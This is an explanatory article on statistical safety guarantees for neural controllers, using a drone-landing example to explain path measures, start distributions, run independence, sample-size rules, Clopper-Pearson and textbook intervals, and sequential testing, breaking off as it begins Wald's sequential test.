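# Statistical safety guarantees for neural controllers, before and during deployment

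## What a statistical safety guarantee says

A neural controller is a neural network that chooses the actions of a physical or simulated system, such as a drone, a car or a robot. It chooses each action based on what the system observes at that moment, often many times a second. A statistical safety guarantee gives an upper bound on the probability that the system does something unsafe, along with a confidence level that indicates how much to trust the tests behind that bound. Engineers usually obtain one by running the system many times in simulation and counting the failures.

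Neural controllers already fly drones. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in knockout races in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that ran at 500 Hz, according to DroneXL (2026). *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, from the university's MAVLab, explains that the network sends commands directly to the motors, with no conventional controller in between. A crash during a race destroys a drone, but one near people could injure or kill someone, so somebody has to estimate beforehand how often crashes will happen.

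The example from here on is a drone that a neural network lands on a pad. Each attempt, or run, lasts 500 control steps, which is ten seconds at 50 decisions a second. A run is unsafe if the drone touches down too fast or off the pad.

### The closed loop

At every step the network reads the drone's height, speed and position and sets the thrust of the motors. Gravity, the motors and the wind then move the drone, and the network reads the result. Controller and environment together, each responding to the other, form a closed loop. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, write the loop as a single equation:

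x_{t+1} = φ(x_t, π(x_t), w_t)

Here x_t is the state of the system at step t, π is the controller, w_t is a disturbance such as a gust, and φ is the physics that determines the next state from these. The start state and the sequence of disturbances determine the whole run, so all the randomness in the system comes from them.

The loop makes safety hard to judge from the network alone. A thrust that is slightly wrong at step 40 puts the drone in a slightly different place at step 41, where the network may do better or worse, and 460 more decisions follow. A network can therefore pass a check on single calls and still crash the drone. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that most research on verifying neural networks has dealt with single calls, such as the classification of one image.

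### From open choices to a probability over runs

The standard mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process. In the compact version that Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use, it has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each start state, and a transition function that gives, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. (If the network keeps a memory of past observations, that memory counts as part of the state.)

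A Markov decision process leaves open which action to take. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) describes how, once a controller chooses the actions, the process becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. The chain determines one probability distribution over complete runs, called the path measure. In the general formula given by the textbook chapter *Policy Validation*, the probability of a single run is the probability of its start state multiplied by the probability of each transition along the way.

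In a toy example, a drone lands in three steps. It starts centred over the pad with probability 0.9 and drifting to one side with probability 0.1. In each of the first two steps, a centred drone stays centred with probability 0.95; otherwise a gust sets it drifting. A drifting drone can make a hard correction, which returns it to the centre with probability 0.8, or a gentle one, which does so with probability 0.5. The third step is the touchdown, which is safe with probability 0.99 if the drone is centred and 0.5 if it is drifting.

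So far there is no failure probability to calculate, because nobody has said which correction the drone makes. Now install a network that always corrects hard. The run in which the drone starts centred, drifts, recovers and lands safely has probability

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.036.

Of the sixteen possible runs, eight end in failure, and their probabilities add up to 3.9%. If the network always corrects gently, the failure probability is 5.5% for the same wind and pad. A failure probability therefore depends on both the controller and the environment.

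The same idea applies to the full drone. The safety property is a rule that sorts complete runs into safe and unsafe, and the horizon H is the number of steps the rule covers, here 500. Each run scores 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The average score under the path measure is the violation probability p, the true chance that a run drawn from that measure is unsafe.

Under this rule, a drone still hovering at step 500 counts as safe because it has neither touched down too fast nor missed the pad. A network that never lands therefore has p = 0. If the drone is also required to land, that requirement has to be part of the property.

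### Why engineers sample

In the toy example, we found p by addition. That is impractical for a real drone, which needs about a dozen numbers to describe its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Dividing each into just 100 levels gives 10^24 states. Exhaustive methods try to avoid this problem by reasoning about whole regions of states at once. When they succeed, they give a stronger guarantee than any statistical method, but they often fail. Curcio and colleagues note that for general nonlinear physics with continuous uncertainty, finding a controller that meets its requirements in every scenario is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle all cases.

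Some cases can still be tractable, but mostly those with small networks. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type, while the best robot controllers increasingly rely on transformers and diffusion models. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a recent exhaustive method. In its benchmark problems, the controllers were small, and most of the looseness in the computed bounds came from approximating the physics, not the network. Its experiments with image-based control took 120 GPU-hours.

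Statistical model checking (SMC) samples complete runs of the closed loop, checks each against the safety property and puts a statistical error bound on the result. The tester only needs to be able to execute the network, not analyse it, and the memory required doesn't grow with the number of states in the system. The weakness, which Gros and colleagues also acknowledge, is that the rarer a failure is, the more runs the tester needs to learn anything useful about it.

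### Two probabilities in one claim

A sample of runs gives an estimate of p, and an estimate is not yet a guarantee. In one example in *Policy Validation*, 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft produced three collisions, an estimate of 0.03%. The usual 95% interval around that figure stretches from 0.064% down to slightly below zero, which no collision probability can be. A guarantee has to be more careful, and the common form is this:

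*With confidence at least 1 − δ, the violation probability p is at most ε.*

The guarantee involves two different probabilities. One of them, the violation bound ε, applies to future runs. If the claim is true and ε is 1%, each new landing drawn from the same path measure has at most a 1% chance of being unsafe. This risk adds up over many landings. At p = 1%, the probability that 100 independent landings are all safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

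| Independent landings | All safe if p = 1% | All safe if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

An operator who wants a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 landings without a failure needs p to be at most about 0.01%. The operator therefore can't tell from the certificate alone whether a given ε is small enough, because that depends on how often the drone will fly.

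The error chance δ comes from the random draw of test runs, since the true p is fixed. Suppose a tester certifies "p is at most 1%" after seeing 100 safe landings in a row. A controller with p = 2% lands safely all 100 times with probability 13%, so the tester would wrongly certify it about one time in eight. For a controller with p only just above 1%, the chance of wrong certification is about 37%. This rule therefore has a δ of about 37%, which is far too high for most purposes. A longer test would lower it.

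Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues describe confidence for *PyDSMC*, a software tool for testing neural agents, in terms of repeated use. Of all the intervals the tool returns, a share of at least 1 − δ should contain the true value. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) requires this to hold for every possible value of p, not just on average over those values. It calls methods that meet this requirement "sound" and reports that many existing tools do not meet it.

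A confidence level of 95% means that a controller with p above ε passes the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a particular certified controller has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on which controllers are tested. Suppose a supplier submits 100 controllers, all with p above ε, to a test with δ = 5%. Up to about five will pass by luck, and every certificate issued will be false.

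Even a fairly mild safety guarantee can be hard to obtain. Curcio and colleagues tested 25 publicly available pre-trained controllers for simulated walking and hopping robots, with ε and δ both at 1%. The controllers were official releases trained with standard methods, and safety essentially meant that the robot stayed upright. Nineteen did not qualify for the guarantee. Some of those may still have had a p of 1% or less, because a single unsafe run in the sample was enough to withhold the certificate, and a controller with p = 0.2% could easily have produced one.

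### What the claim leaves out

A bound on p limits the average failure rate over the whole population of runs, so it can hide conditions in which failure is much more likely. Suppose one landing in 100 meets a strong gust, and the network crashes the drone in all of those landings and no others. Then p is exactly 1%, and a certificate with ε = 1% is true, but it is no help in judging the risk of landing in a strong gust. The risk in the aircraft example in *Policy Validation* is similarly uneven. The best available strategy is quite safe when more than 20 seconds remain before a possible collision, but with very little time left even that strategy cannot always avoid one, because the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough.

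A statistical guarantee also doesn't cover the worst case. Any ε above zero allows some unsafe runs, and p measures how often they happen, not how bad they are. A touchdown slightly over the speed limit counts the same as a crash into a crowd. Researchers sometimes describe a statistical guarantee as if it were absolute. Curcio and colleagues write that their controller for a simulated humanoid guarantees that it "never falls regardless of its initial state", but their certificate supports only the claim that, with 99% confidence, at most one scenario in 100 breaks the specification.

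The path measure covers only the conditions that someone chose to include. If the simulator drew wind speeds of up to 8 metres per second, the bound on p does not apply to a landing at 12 metres per second. Adding more runs reduces the statistical error for the sampled conditions but does not extend the bound to other conditions.

Everything so far is offline checking, which takes place before deployment and evaluates the system using complete runs or a model. It gives an a priori guarantee that covers future landings as a population. Online monitoring takes place during a run. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that uses the part of an execution observed so far to predict whether the rest will satisfy the property, though sometimes it is too early to tell. For the drone, offline checking might establish before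 the first flight that at most 1% of landings go wrong. That figure is of little help at step 300 of a particular landing, when the drone is two metres to the left of the pad and sinking fast. A monitor has to base its prediction on what this drone is doing. The paper recommends using both offline checking and online monitoring.

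## Setting up runs that can be sampled

The bound from offline checking holds only if the test runs are independent draws from one path measure. Several things in the set-up can break this condition without causing an error message, and the percentage of runs that fail is then no longer an estimate of p.

### Where the runs start

The tester first needs a rule for drawing each start state at random. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and p(s) is the failure probability of runs that start there, then

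p = Σ_s μ(s) · p(s).

The controller and its environment determine p(s), but the tester picks μ. Suppose the drone can begin its descent up to 6 metres to the side of the pad and fails more often the further out it starts. One tester copies the start positions from the operator's flight logs, while another spreads them evenly between 0 and 6 metres.

| Distance from the pad at the start | Failure probability | Share of starts, flight logs | Share of starts, even spread |
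|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 m | 0.1% | 90% | 1/3 |
| 2–4 m | 0.5% | 9% | 1/3 |
| 4–6 m | 6% | 1% | 1/3 |

With the flight logs, p = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 6% ≈ 0.2%. With the even spread, p = (0.1% + 0.5% + 6%) / 3 = 2.2%, eleven times as high for the same network in the same wind. A claim with ε = 1% is therefore true for the tester who uses the flight logs but false for the one who uses the even spread. "Evenly spread" is also ambiguous. If the tester spreads the starts evenly over the *area* of the circle, instead of putting a third in each ring, five ninths of them land in the outer ring and p rises to 3.5%.

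The failure count doesn't reveal a badly chosen start distribution, so the tester has to compare the sampled starts with real ones or sort the failures by where the runs began. In the flight-log sample, the outer ring supplies 1% of the starts and about 31% of the failures. Sorting also lets the tester reweight the three failure probabilities for an operator with different habits, without flying any new runs.

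### A probability for every chance event

Gusts, sensor noise and motor delays need probabilities too. A range such as "wind of up to 8 metres per second" doesn't determine p, because the drone may land safely in a breeze and crash near the limit.

The tester doesn't have to know the values of these probabilities. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) point out in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that claims about a fixed number of steps can be checked by observing runs, with no other knowledge of the system. In real test flights, the actual weather determines the conditions for each run. In a simulator, somebody has to specify the distribution to sample from, and may be guessing.

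Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, separate the randomness of a coin toss from ignorance of the coin's bias. More tosses reduce the ignorance, but only about the coin on the table. If the simulator produces a gust in 5% of landings and the real figure is 15%, a million simulated landings will give a very precise answer for 5%. A tester who is unsure of such a figure can repeat the test at several values and see how much p moves. (A later section deals with simulators that get the physics wrong.)

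### Choices left open

A network determines the drone's choices. Other people near the pad, such as a pilot, a pedestrian or an attacker, may also make choices, and these have no given probability distribution. Until someone specifies one, the system has no path measure and p is undefined.

What remains defined is a range. A strategy is a rule that picks one option wherever a choice is open. Each strategy σ gives its own failure probability p_σ, and the cautious figure is the worst case over all of them:

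p_max = sup_σ p_σ.

Gros and colleagues report that several statistical model checkers accept models with open choices and still return a single number, because they pick among the options with equal probability, usually without the user having asked for that. This number can be very misleading. For example, a person beside the pad might either stand still or step forward at each of ten moments, and the drone swerves off the pad only if the person steps forward all ten times. With random choices, that happens in one landing out of 1,024, so the tool returns a failure probability of about 0.1%. But if the person simply walks towards the pad, the failure probability is 100%.

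A tester could try many strategies and keep the worst. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) does this by storing each strategy as a 32-bit number. When a run reaches an open choice, the tool feeds that number and the current state into a hash function, which scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input. The output selects the option, so the tool can try a great many strategies without keeping a table for any of them.

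A random sample of strategies may miss the worst one. The person beside the pad has 1,024 fixed patterns of movement, of which one is harmful, and 100 random draws miss it with probability 91%. The worst strategy found therefore gives only a lower bound on p_max, subject to sampling error. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and D'Argenio and colleagues explain that sampling cannot supply one in finite time without further knowledge of the model.

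That leaves the tester with three honest options: model the person with a probability distribution and state that distribution in the claim, compute the worst case exhaustively if the model is small enough, or limit the claim to landings with nobody near the pad.

### Resetting the simulator

After each run, the tester must reset the system to a new state drawn from the start distribution. Kueffner and colleagues list three kinds of access to a system. The strongest lets the tester begin in any state, a more realistic kind allows only a reset to the start, and the weakest provides a fixed batch of old data. Resetting to the start is enough for estimating p. Old flight logs usually are not enough, because an earlier controller flew those landings, so they are samples from that controller's path measure.

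A reset has to clear everything that could influence the next landing, including the network's memory of past observations, the battery level and any gust still in progress. If something is left over, the failure rate may drift during the test. One way to check is to repeat a few landings in a freshly started simulator, with the same random numbers, and compare the results.

### Keeping the runs independent

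A simulator's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If the reset also restores the seed, the tester gets 1,000 copies of one landing. A controller with p = 10% would then have a 90% chance of landing safely in all 1,000 runs, compared with practically zero if the runs were independent. The tester can detect this mistake by checking whether the touchdown speeds agree to the last decimal place.

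Partial sharing is harder to spot. Suppose the tester uses ten seeds, and each seed fixes the wind pattern for a batch of 100 landings. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of runs, m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same batch. With n = 1,000, m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the sample gives about as much information as 92 independent landings. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a simple remedy. Each of its ten seeds produced three related test episodes, so it averaged the results within each seed and computed the uncertainty from the ten averages.

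They also gave every method they compared the same starting situations. Sharing them is harmless and often useful, because no controller can then look better just by getting easier landings. Only the runs within each controller's sample need to be independent of one another.

Cutting one long flight into 500-step pieces causes a similar problem. Each piece begins where the last one ended, so the drone's own behaviour determines the start states. A spell of bad wind can also disrupt several neighbouring pieces.

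### What the tester needs from the network

The tester only has to execute the network, so the number of layers affects only how long each call takes. A hand-written controller could replace the network without changing the procedure. Mazouni and colleagues add that the environment can't be replaced as freely, at least in Deep Statistical Model Checking, the method described below. That method needs a formal model of the task that a computer can execute.

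The tester also has to decide what counts as part of the controller. A network may pick an action that is impossible in the current state. Gros and colleagues call such a state stalled and send the run to an extra state that it never leaves. They could have used the network's highest-ranked possible action instead, but they wanted to count an impossible choice as a defect. Either rule works if the deployed system follows it too. If the drone's software replaces impossible commands in flight and the test software does not, the test covers a different controller from the one deployed.

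Each run also has to be short enough to make thousands of them practical. In the experiments by Gros and colleagues, one call to the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. At that speed, the 500 calls in a drone landing take 0.5 to 2 seconds, and 10,000 landings take 1.4 to 5.6 hours on one processor, plus the time for simulating the physics. Since the runs are independent, many processors can share them. With a real drone and two minutes per landing, the same test would take two weeks of nonstop flying.

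### Deep Statistical Model Checking

Gros and colleagues combined these pieces in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) and extended the experiments in 2022. In their method, DSMC, the trained network chooses the actions in a Markov decision process, as in the three-step landing example. At each step that requires an action, the simulation passes the current state to the network and takes the action the network returns.

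The test case is Racetrack, originally a pencil-and-paper game. A car moves over a grid from a start line to a goal line, and its state is its position and velocity. At each step the network picks one of nine accelerations, which change the horizontal and vertical speed by −1, 0 or +1. The car then moves by its new velocity, and it crashes if its path touches a wall or leaves the grid. The acceleration sometimes fails, as it might on a slippery road, and the car keeps its old velocity. The modeller chooses how often this happens. The standard failure rate here was 20%, while an earlier Racetrack study, *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020), used 10%.

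The networks were small, with 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and nine outputs. In training, a car gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 20 to 50 points for crashing. Later rewards counted for slightly less than earlier ones, to encourage short routes. The team chose these values because they made learning work well, so a high training score does not measure safety. DSMC directly measured the probability that the car eventually crashes and the probability that it reaches the goal without crashing.

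The team estimated the crash probability separately for each starting cell instead of averaging over all starts. On each of three maps, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring, they placed the car at rest in every cell, estimated the probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and coloured the cell accordingly. The 95% applies to each cell separately, so on a map with hundreds of cells a few estimates may be off by more than 0.01. Crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1 on Barto-small and above 0.5 over significant parts of the track on Ring. The published accounts differ on Barto-big. The 2022 article groups it with Ring, while *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022), a dissertation by one of the team, describes the network as relatively safe there, with crash probabilities mostly below 0.1.

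An engineer can't tell from a crash probability alone whether the network is at fault, since even a perfect driver sometimes hits a wall on a slippery road. Racetrack is small enough for an exhaustive model checker to compute the best goal probability that any driver could achieve from each cell. The team did this on Barto-big after raising the noise from the 20% used in training to 50%. The network came close to the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere, so the extra noise explains only part of its failures. Klauck reports that near the start line the noise sometimes helped by pushing the car out of an area where the network had learned to stop or drive in circles.

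Counting only crashes can overrate a network, because a car that drives in circles never crashes. This would have happened in the first half of Barto-big, where, from many cells, some runs neither crashed nor reached the goal.

The maps also revealed faults that the training scores did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training on Barto-big, the average score rose slightly and the goal probability improved over the map as a whole, but in one area near the start that probability dropped below 0.25. The start distribution mattered in training as well as in testing. On Ring, where two routes lead to the goal, a network that always trained from the start line happened to find the bottom route first and never learned the top one. A test that also began on the start line could have missed this, because the car would have kept taking the bottom route.

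To see how the method scales, the team divided the cells of Barto-big more and more finely, up to a model with almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per cell hardly rose. Daca and colleagues compare this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people are asked, not on the size of the country. The time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the size of the map, because each run took more steps. Because it coloured in whole maps for many networks, the study used 158,377 hours of processing, or about 18 years on a single machine.

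Racetrack is much simpler than real driving. The car is alone on the track, its exact position and speed are known, the weather is constant, and the grid is coarse. The experiments are good evidence that the method works when somebody has a correct model of the task, but no evidence that a neural network can drive safely. The networks tested often failed to drive safely on Racetrack itself.

### Bounded and unbounded horizons

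The drone's safety property covers 500 steps. Budde and colleagues explain that with a bounded horizon like this, the simulation only has to generate runs of the required length. An unbounded claim, such as "the drone will never drift out of its zone, however long it hovers", is much harder to support.

Suppose a hovering drone has the same small probability q of drifting out of its zone at every step. If q is zero, it never leaves, but if q is one in a million, it eventually leaves with probability 1. Even in the second case, a tester who watches 1,000 runs of 500 steps each, or half a million steps, has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure. After a test with no failures, the tester therefore can't tell a drone that never fails from one that is certain to fail eventually. The difference hardly matters for the 500-step claim, because the probability p of failing within a run is either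 zero or about 0.05%.

More runs reduce the q that can go undetected, but never to zero. Kueffner and colleagues state more generally that finite samples cannot rule out a transition of arbitrarily small probability, so a guarantee over an infinite horizon needs extra knowledge. This can be knowledge of which transitions are possible, or a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition.

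Daca and colleagues show how p_min helps with an example in which a run enters a pair of states and moves back and forth between them. The system reaches its target with probability 0.5 if the pair has no exit, but with probability 1 if it has an exit to the target, however unlikely at each visit, because the run will eventually take it. If the tester knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, the probability that an exit stays unused through 500 visits is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. So after seeing both states about 500 times each, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that the run is trapped, and stop it.

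For the hovering drone, half a million safe steps would be enough if the tester knew that q is either zero or at least one in 100,000. The chance of missing a q of that size is again about 0.7%. Knowing p_min is the hard part. In a model written by hand, the tester can often find the smallest probability by reading the model. A physical drone may have no smallest transition probability, because real wind varies continuously, and the tester would first have to build a coarser model with a finite number of states.

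A cap on run length turns an unbounded claim into a bounded one. The question in DSMC is whether the car *eventually* crashes, but Gros and colleagues stopped every run after 10,000 steps. Klauck describes a setting that treats a run at the cap as one that will never reach its target. If the target is the goal line, this is cautious because it counts against the network. If the target is a crash, a car still driving at step 10,000 is counted as never crashing, even though it might crash later. A tester who uses a cap should state the number of steps in the claim.

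### Language models as controllers

Language models that act as agents, for example by writing code or operating other software, meet only some of these conditions. A tester can run them as black boxes. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) even checked some exhaustively, but only in small, fully modelled tasks, with fixed seeds and no memory of earlier steps. For an agent in ordinary use, the state also includes its memory and its history of tool calls, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), and a reset has to clear both. Sampling is well suited to measuring random variation between runs, such as that in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), where one coding agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the same set of tasks in ten repetitions. However, the runs may not be independent. *Improving Repair Agents with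 Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that even a model set to pick the likeliest next word every time can vary with how the server groups requests, so outcomes may depend on what else the server is doing. Sampling can also take a lot of computation, since the 60,000 runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* averaged about 426,000 tokens (pieces of words) each. The condition about open choices is probably the hardest to meet, because users, websites and attackers all influence what an agent does next. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from sampled agent runs and gives a statistical guarantee for it, but the guarantee is relative to the process that produced the samples, so it does not cover attackers if that process contained none.

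## How many runs to do and when to stop

If the runs are independent draws from one path measure, each landing is unsafe with probability p, like a toss of a biased coin. The tester has to decide how many runs to do, and two early papers on SMC approached this differently. In *Probabilistic verification of discrete event systems using acceptance sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) tested whether a probability meets a given threshold and limited the chance of a wrong answer. In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) approximated the probability itself. Their tool handled the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about processes that compete for shared resources, with 500 philosophers.

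For a safety certificate, it is enough to know whether p is at most ε. Estimating the value of p usually takes more runs.

### When no run fails

The simplest test is to certify the controller only if all n runs are safe. Suppose the controller is bad, with p above ε. Each run is then safe with probability below 1 − ε, and all n runs are safe with probability below (1 − ε)^n. To keep the chance of a false certificate within δ, the tester needs

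(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε and δ both at 1%, 458 runs are just too few, because 0.99^458 is 1.002%. The tester needs 459.

| Clean runs needed | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| ε = 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| ε = 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9%, by cutting δ from 1% to 0.1%, takes only about 50% more runs, while cutting ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. At δ = 5%, the number of runs needed is about 3/ε. A later section covers values of p too small for ordinary runs to show. At the speeds assumed earlier, calling the network takes 4 to 15 minutes in total for 459 simulated landings, and the same test with a real drone takes about 15 hours.

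The rule often rejects good controllers. A controller with p = 0.2%, a fifth of the failure rate the bound allows, completes 459 landings without a failure only 40% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a controller would need a p of about 0.01%.

A tester can make a good controller more likely to pass by allowing a few failures and doing more runs. For the same ε and δ, a test that allows one failure needs 662 runs, and a test that allows two needs 838. The controller with p = 0.2% passes the first with probability 62% and the second with probability 76%. The tester has to choose one of the three tests before the first run.

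### Estimating p when some runs fail

If k of n runs fail, the natural estimate of the failure probability p is p̂ = k/n. The tester wants to know how far this estimate may be from p. In 1959, Masashi Okamoto proved a bound on the chance of a large error that holds whatever the value of p, and Wassily Hoeffding later generalised it.

The derivation starts from a single run with score X, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For every number s > 0, the average of e^{s(X − p)} is at most e^{s²/8}. Because the runs are independent, the averages multiply, so for n runs the corresponding limit is e^{ns²/8}. If p̂ exceeds p by at least h, the product of the n terms is at least e^{snh}. A non-negative quantity can reach a level L with probability at most its average divided by L, so

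P(p̂ − p ≥ h) ≤ e^{ns²/8 − snh}.

The best choice is s = 4h, which gives e^{−2nh²}. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the total chance of being off by h or more is at most 2e^{−2nh²}. Setting this to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²).

For a half-width h of 0.01 and δ = 5%, that comes to 18,445 runs. Halving h quadruples the number.

This formula is safe for every p but wasteful when p is small. Its margin is wide enough for a controller that fails half the time, whose results vary the most between samples. Results vary much less when p is near zero.

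The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probabilities of the failure counts instead. For a safety claim, the tester usually needs only its upper end, u. This is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have probability exactly δ:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^{n−i} = δ.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. If the true p is above u, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures was at most δ. With k = 0 the equation becomes (1 − u)^n = δ, which is the zero-failure rule.

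The two methods differ most when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety tests. After 3 failures in 1,000 landings, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 0.8% with Clopper-Pearson and 4.2% with the Okamoto bound.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | 95% upper bound, Clopper-Pearson | 95% upper bound, Okamoto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 13.9% |

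A tester who wants a fixed half-width can also use fewer runs. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs where the Okamoto bound needs 18,445, and they recommend never using the Okamoto bound for probabilities. The 9,701 figure applies when p is near 50%. If the tester expects a much smaller p, a two-stage test needs fewer runs. Suppose 500 preliminary landings produce ten failures. If the tester allots half of δ to this stage, they can conclude that p is below 3.7%, and roughly 2,000 further runs are then enough for a half-width of 0.01.

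The number of runs needed depends on whether the margin is absolute or relative. PyDSMC, the testing tool by Gros and colleagues, uses a relative margin by default, set at 5% of the estimate. For a controller with p = 1%, that is a half-width of 0.05 percentage points and takes roughly 150,000 runs.

### Why the textbook interval is unsound

Introductory statistics courses teach a different formula:

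p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wald interval treats the error in p̂, the observed failure rate, as normally distributed. This works well when there are plenty of both failures and successes, but safety tests have few failures. With none, p̂ and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the "95% interval" runs from 0 to 0. A tester who took this interval literally after watching five safe landings would be 95% confident that the drone never crashes.

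An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true p. If a controller has p = 0.1% and each test has 1,000 runs, about 37% of the tests contain no failure, and in those tests the textbook interval misses the true value. The coverage of this nominal 95% interval is therefore only about 63%. Coverage is better at other values of p, so the average over all p looks respectable, but a sound method has to reach 95% at every p.

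Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in existing SMC tools, some of which also offer other methods. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that support this setting default to a sound method for probabilities, though three of them use the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the user fixes the precision and the tool decides when to stop, only two of ten tools default to a sound method.

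The team also measured coverage on 44 benchmark problems, repeating the test 5,000 times on each with a nominal coverage of 95%. The problems concerned average rewards, such as the expected cost of a run, so the figures do not carry over directly to failure probabilities. The textbook interval's coverage fell as low as 90.8%, and a version that keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough fell to 72.3% on one problem. In a constructed example where one rare, very large reward dominates the average, the textbook interval covered the true value only 39% of the time. The sound methods stayed above 95% throughout.

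The benchmark results are less alarming than the constructed example, and an engineer with hundreds of failures loses little by using the textbook formula. An engineer basing a safety claim on three failures, or none, has no good reason to use it, since Clopper-Pearson takes no longer to compute.

### Looking early

Everything so far assumes that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, people watch the results as they come in. Suppose a tester with ε = δ = 1% plans 459 landings without a failure, and one landing fails. The tester then remembers that 662 landings with one failure would also suffice, and keeps testing.

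Either test alone has an error chance of just under 1%, but using both gives a controller with p just above 1% two chances to pass. It passes the original test with probability 0.99%, and it fails that test but passes the extended one with probability 0.60%, so the real δ is about 1.6%. A second extension, to 838 landings with two failures allowed, raises δ to 2.0%.

If a tester recomputes an ordinary interval after every run, the chance that at least one interval has excluded the true value of p keeps growing. Kueffner and colleagues show that, for some values of p, this is certain to happen at some point if the runs continue forever. An ordinary interval is guaranteed only to be right with probability 1 − δ at each n taken separately. Someone who stops when the result looks good needs a stronger guarantee, that with probability 1 − δ the intervals at all n are right together. Kueffner and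 colleagues found that most earlier work on the kind of problem they study used ordinary intervals where it needed this stronger guarantee, which invalidated its correctness proofs.

One of the first applications of SMC to neural controllers has the same weakness. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) tested three simulated systems. A small network drove an underpowered car up a hill, a network with two layers of 400 neurons walked a two-legged robot, and a third network kept a magnet floating above an electromagnet. Exhaustive verification tools of the time, such as Verisig, could not handle the walking robot's network.

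The procedure draws a batch of runs, calculates the Clopper-Pearson error chance for the threshold claim, and repeats until that chance falls below the chosen level. For the car, a decision took between 2 and 160 runs on average, depending on how far the true probability was from the threshold. The tests indicated that the walking robot covered a distance of 2.4 within five seconds, without falling or veering off, in more than 88% of runs, but that it did not cover 3.0 that often.

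The procedure of Zarei and colleagues can give the wrong answer nearly half the time when the true probability is very close to the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the true probability is 50.01%, the count is almost equally likely to reach the upper or the lower stopping limit first. This contradicts their statement that the procedure gives the right answer with the chosen confidence whenever the true probability differs from the threshold. Budde and colleagues classify a closely related procedure as unsound.

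The experimental conclusions are probably right despite the flaw. Zarei and colleagues repeated each test of the car and the robot 100 times, and at least 98 of the 100 answers agreed in every setting. Most of the true probabilities were evidently far enough from the thresholds that the flaw did little harm. A tester cannot assume this for a new controller, because its p is unknown.

The simplest fix is to divide δ among the looks. If the tester allots 6δ/(π²i²) to look number i, the shares never add up to more than δ, however many looks there are. The first look gets 61% of δ, the second 15% and the third 7%. With ε = δ = 1%, the first look then requires 508 clean runs instead of 459, but the tester may extend the test after a failure. This covers repeated looks at one unchanged controller. Retraining the network between looks raises a different problem, which the next section covers.

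### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a method that usually needs fewer runs. The tester picks two values of p, one clearly acceptable and one clearly not, and keeps a running score of how well each fits the results. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) describes Younes and Simmons's method as sequential testing of this type.

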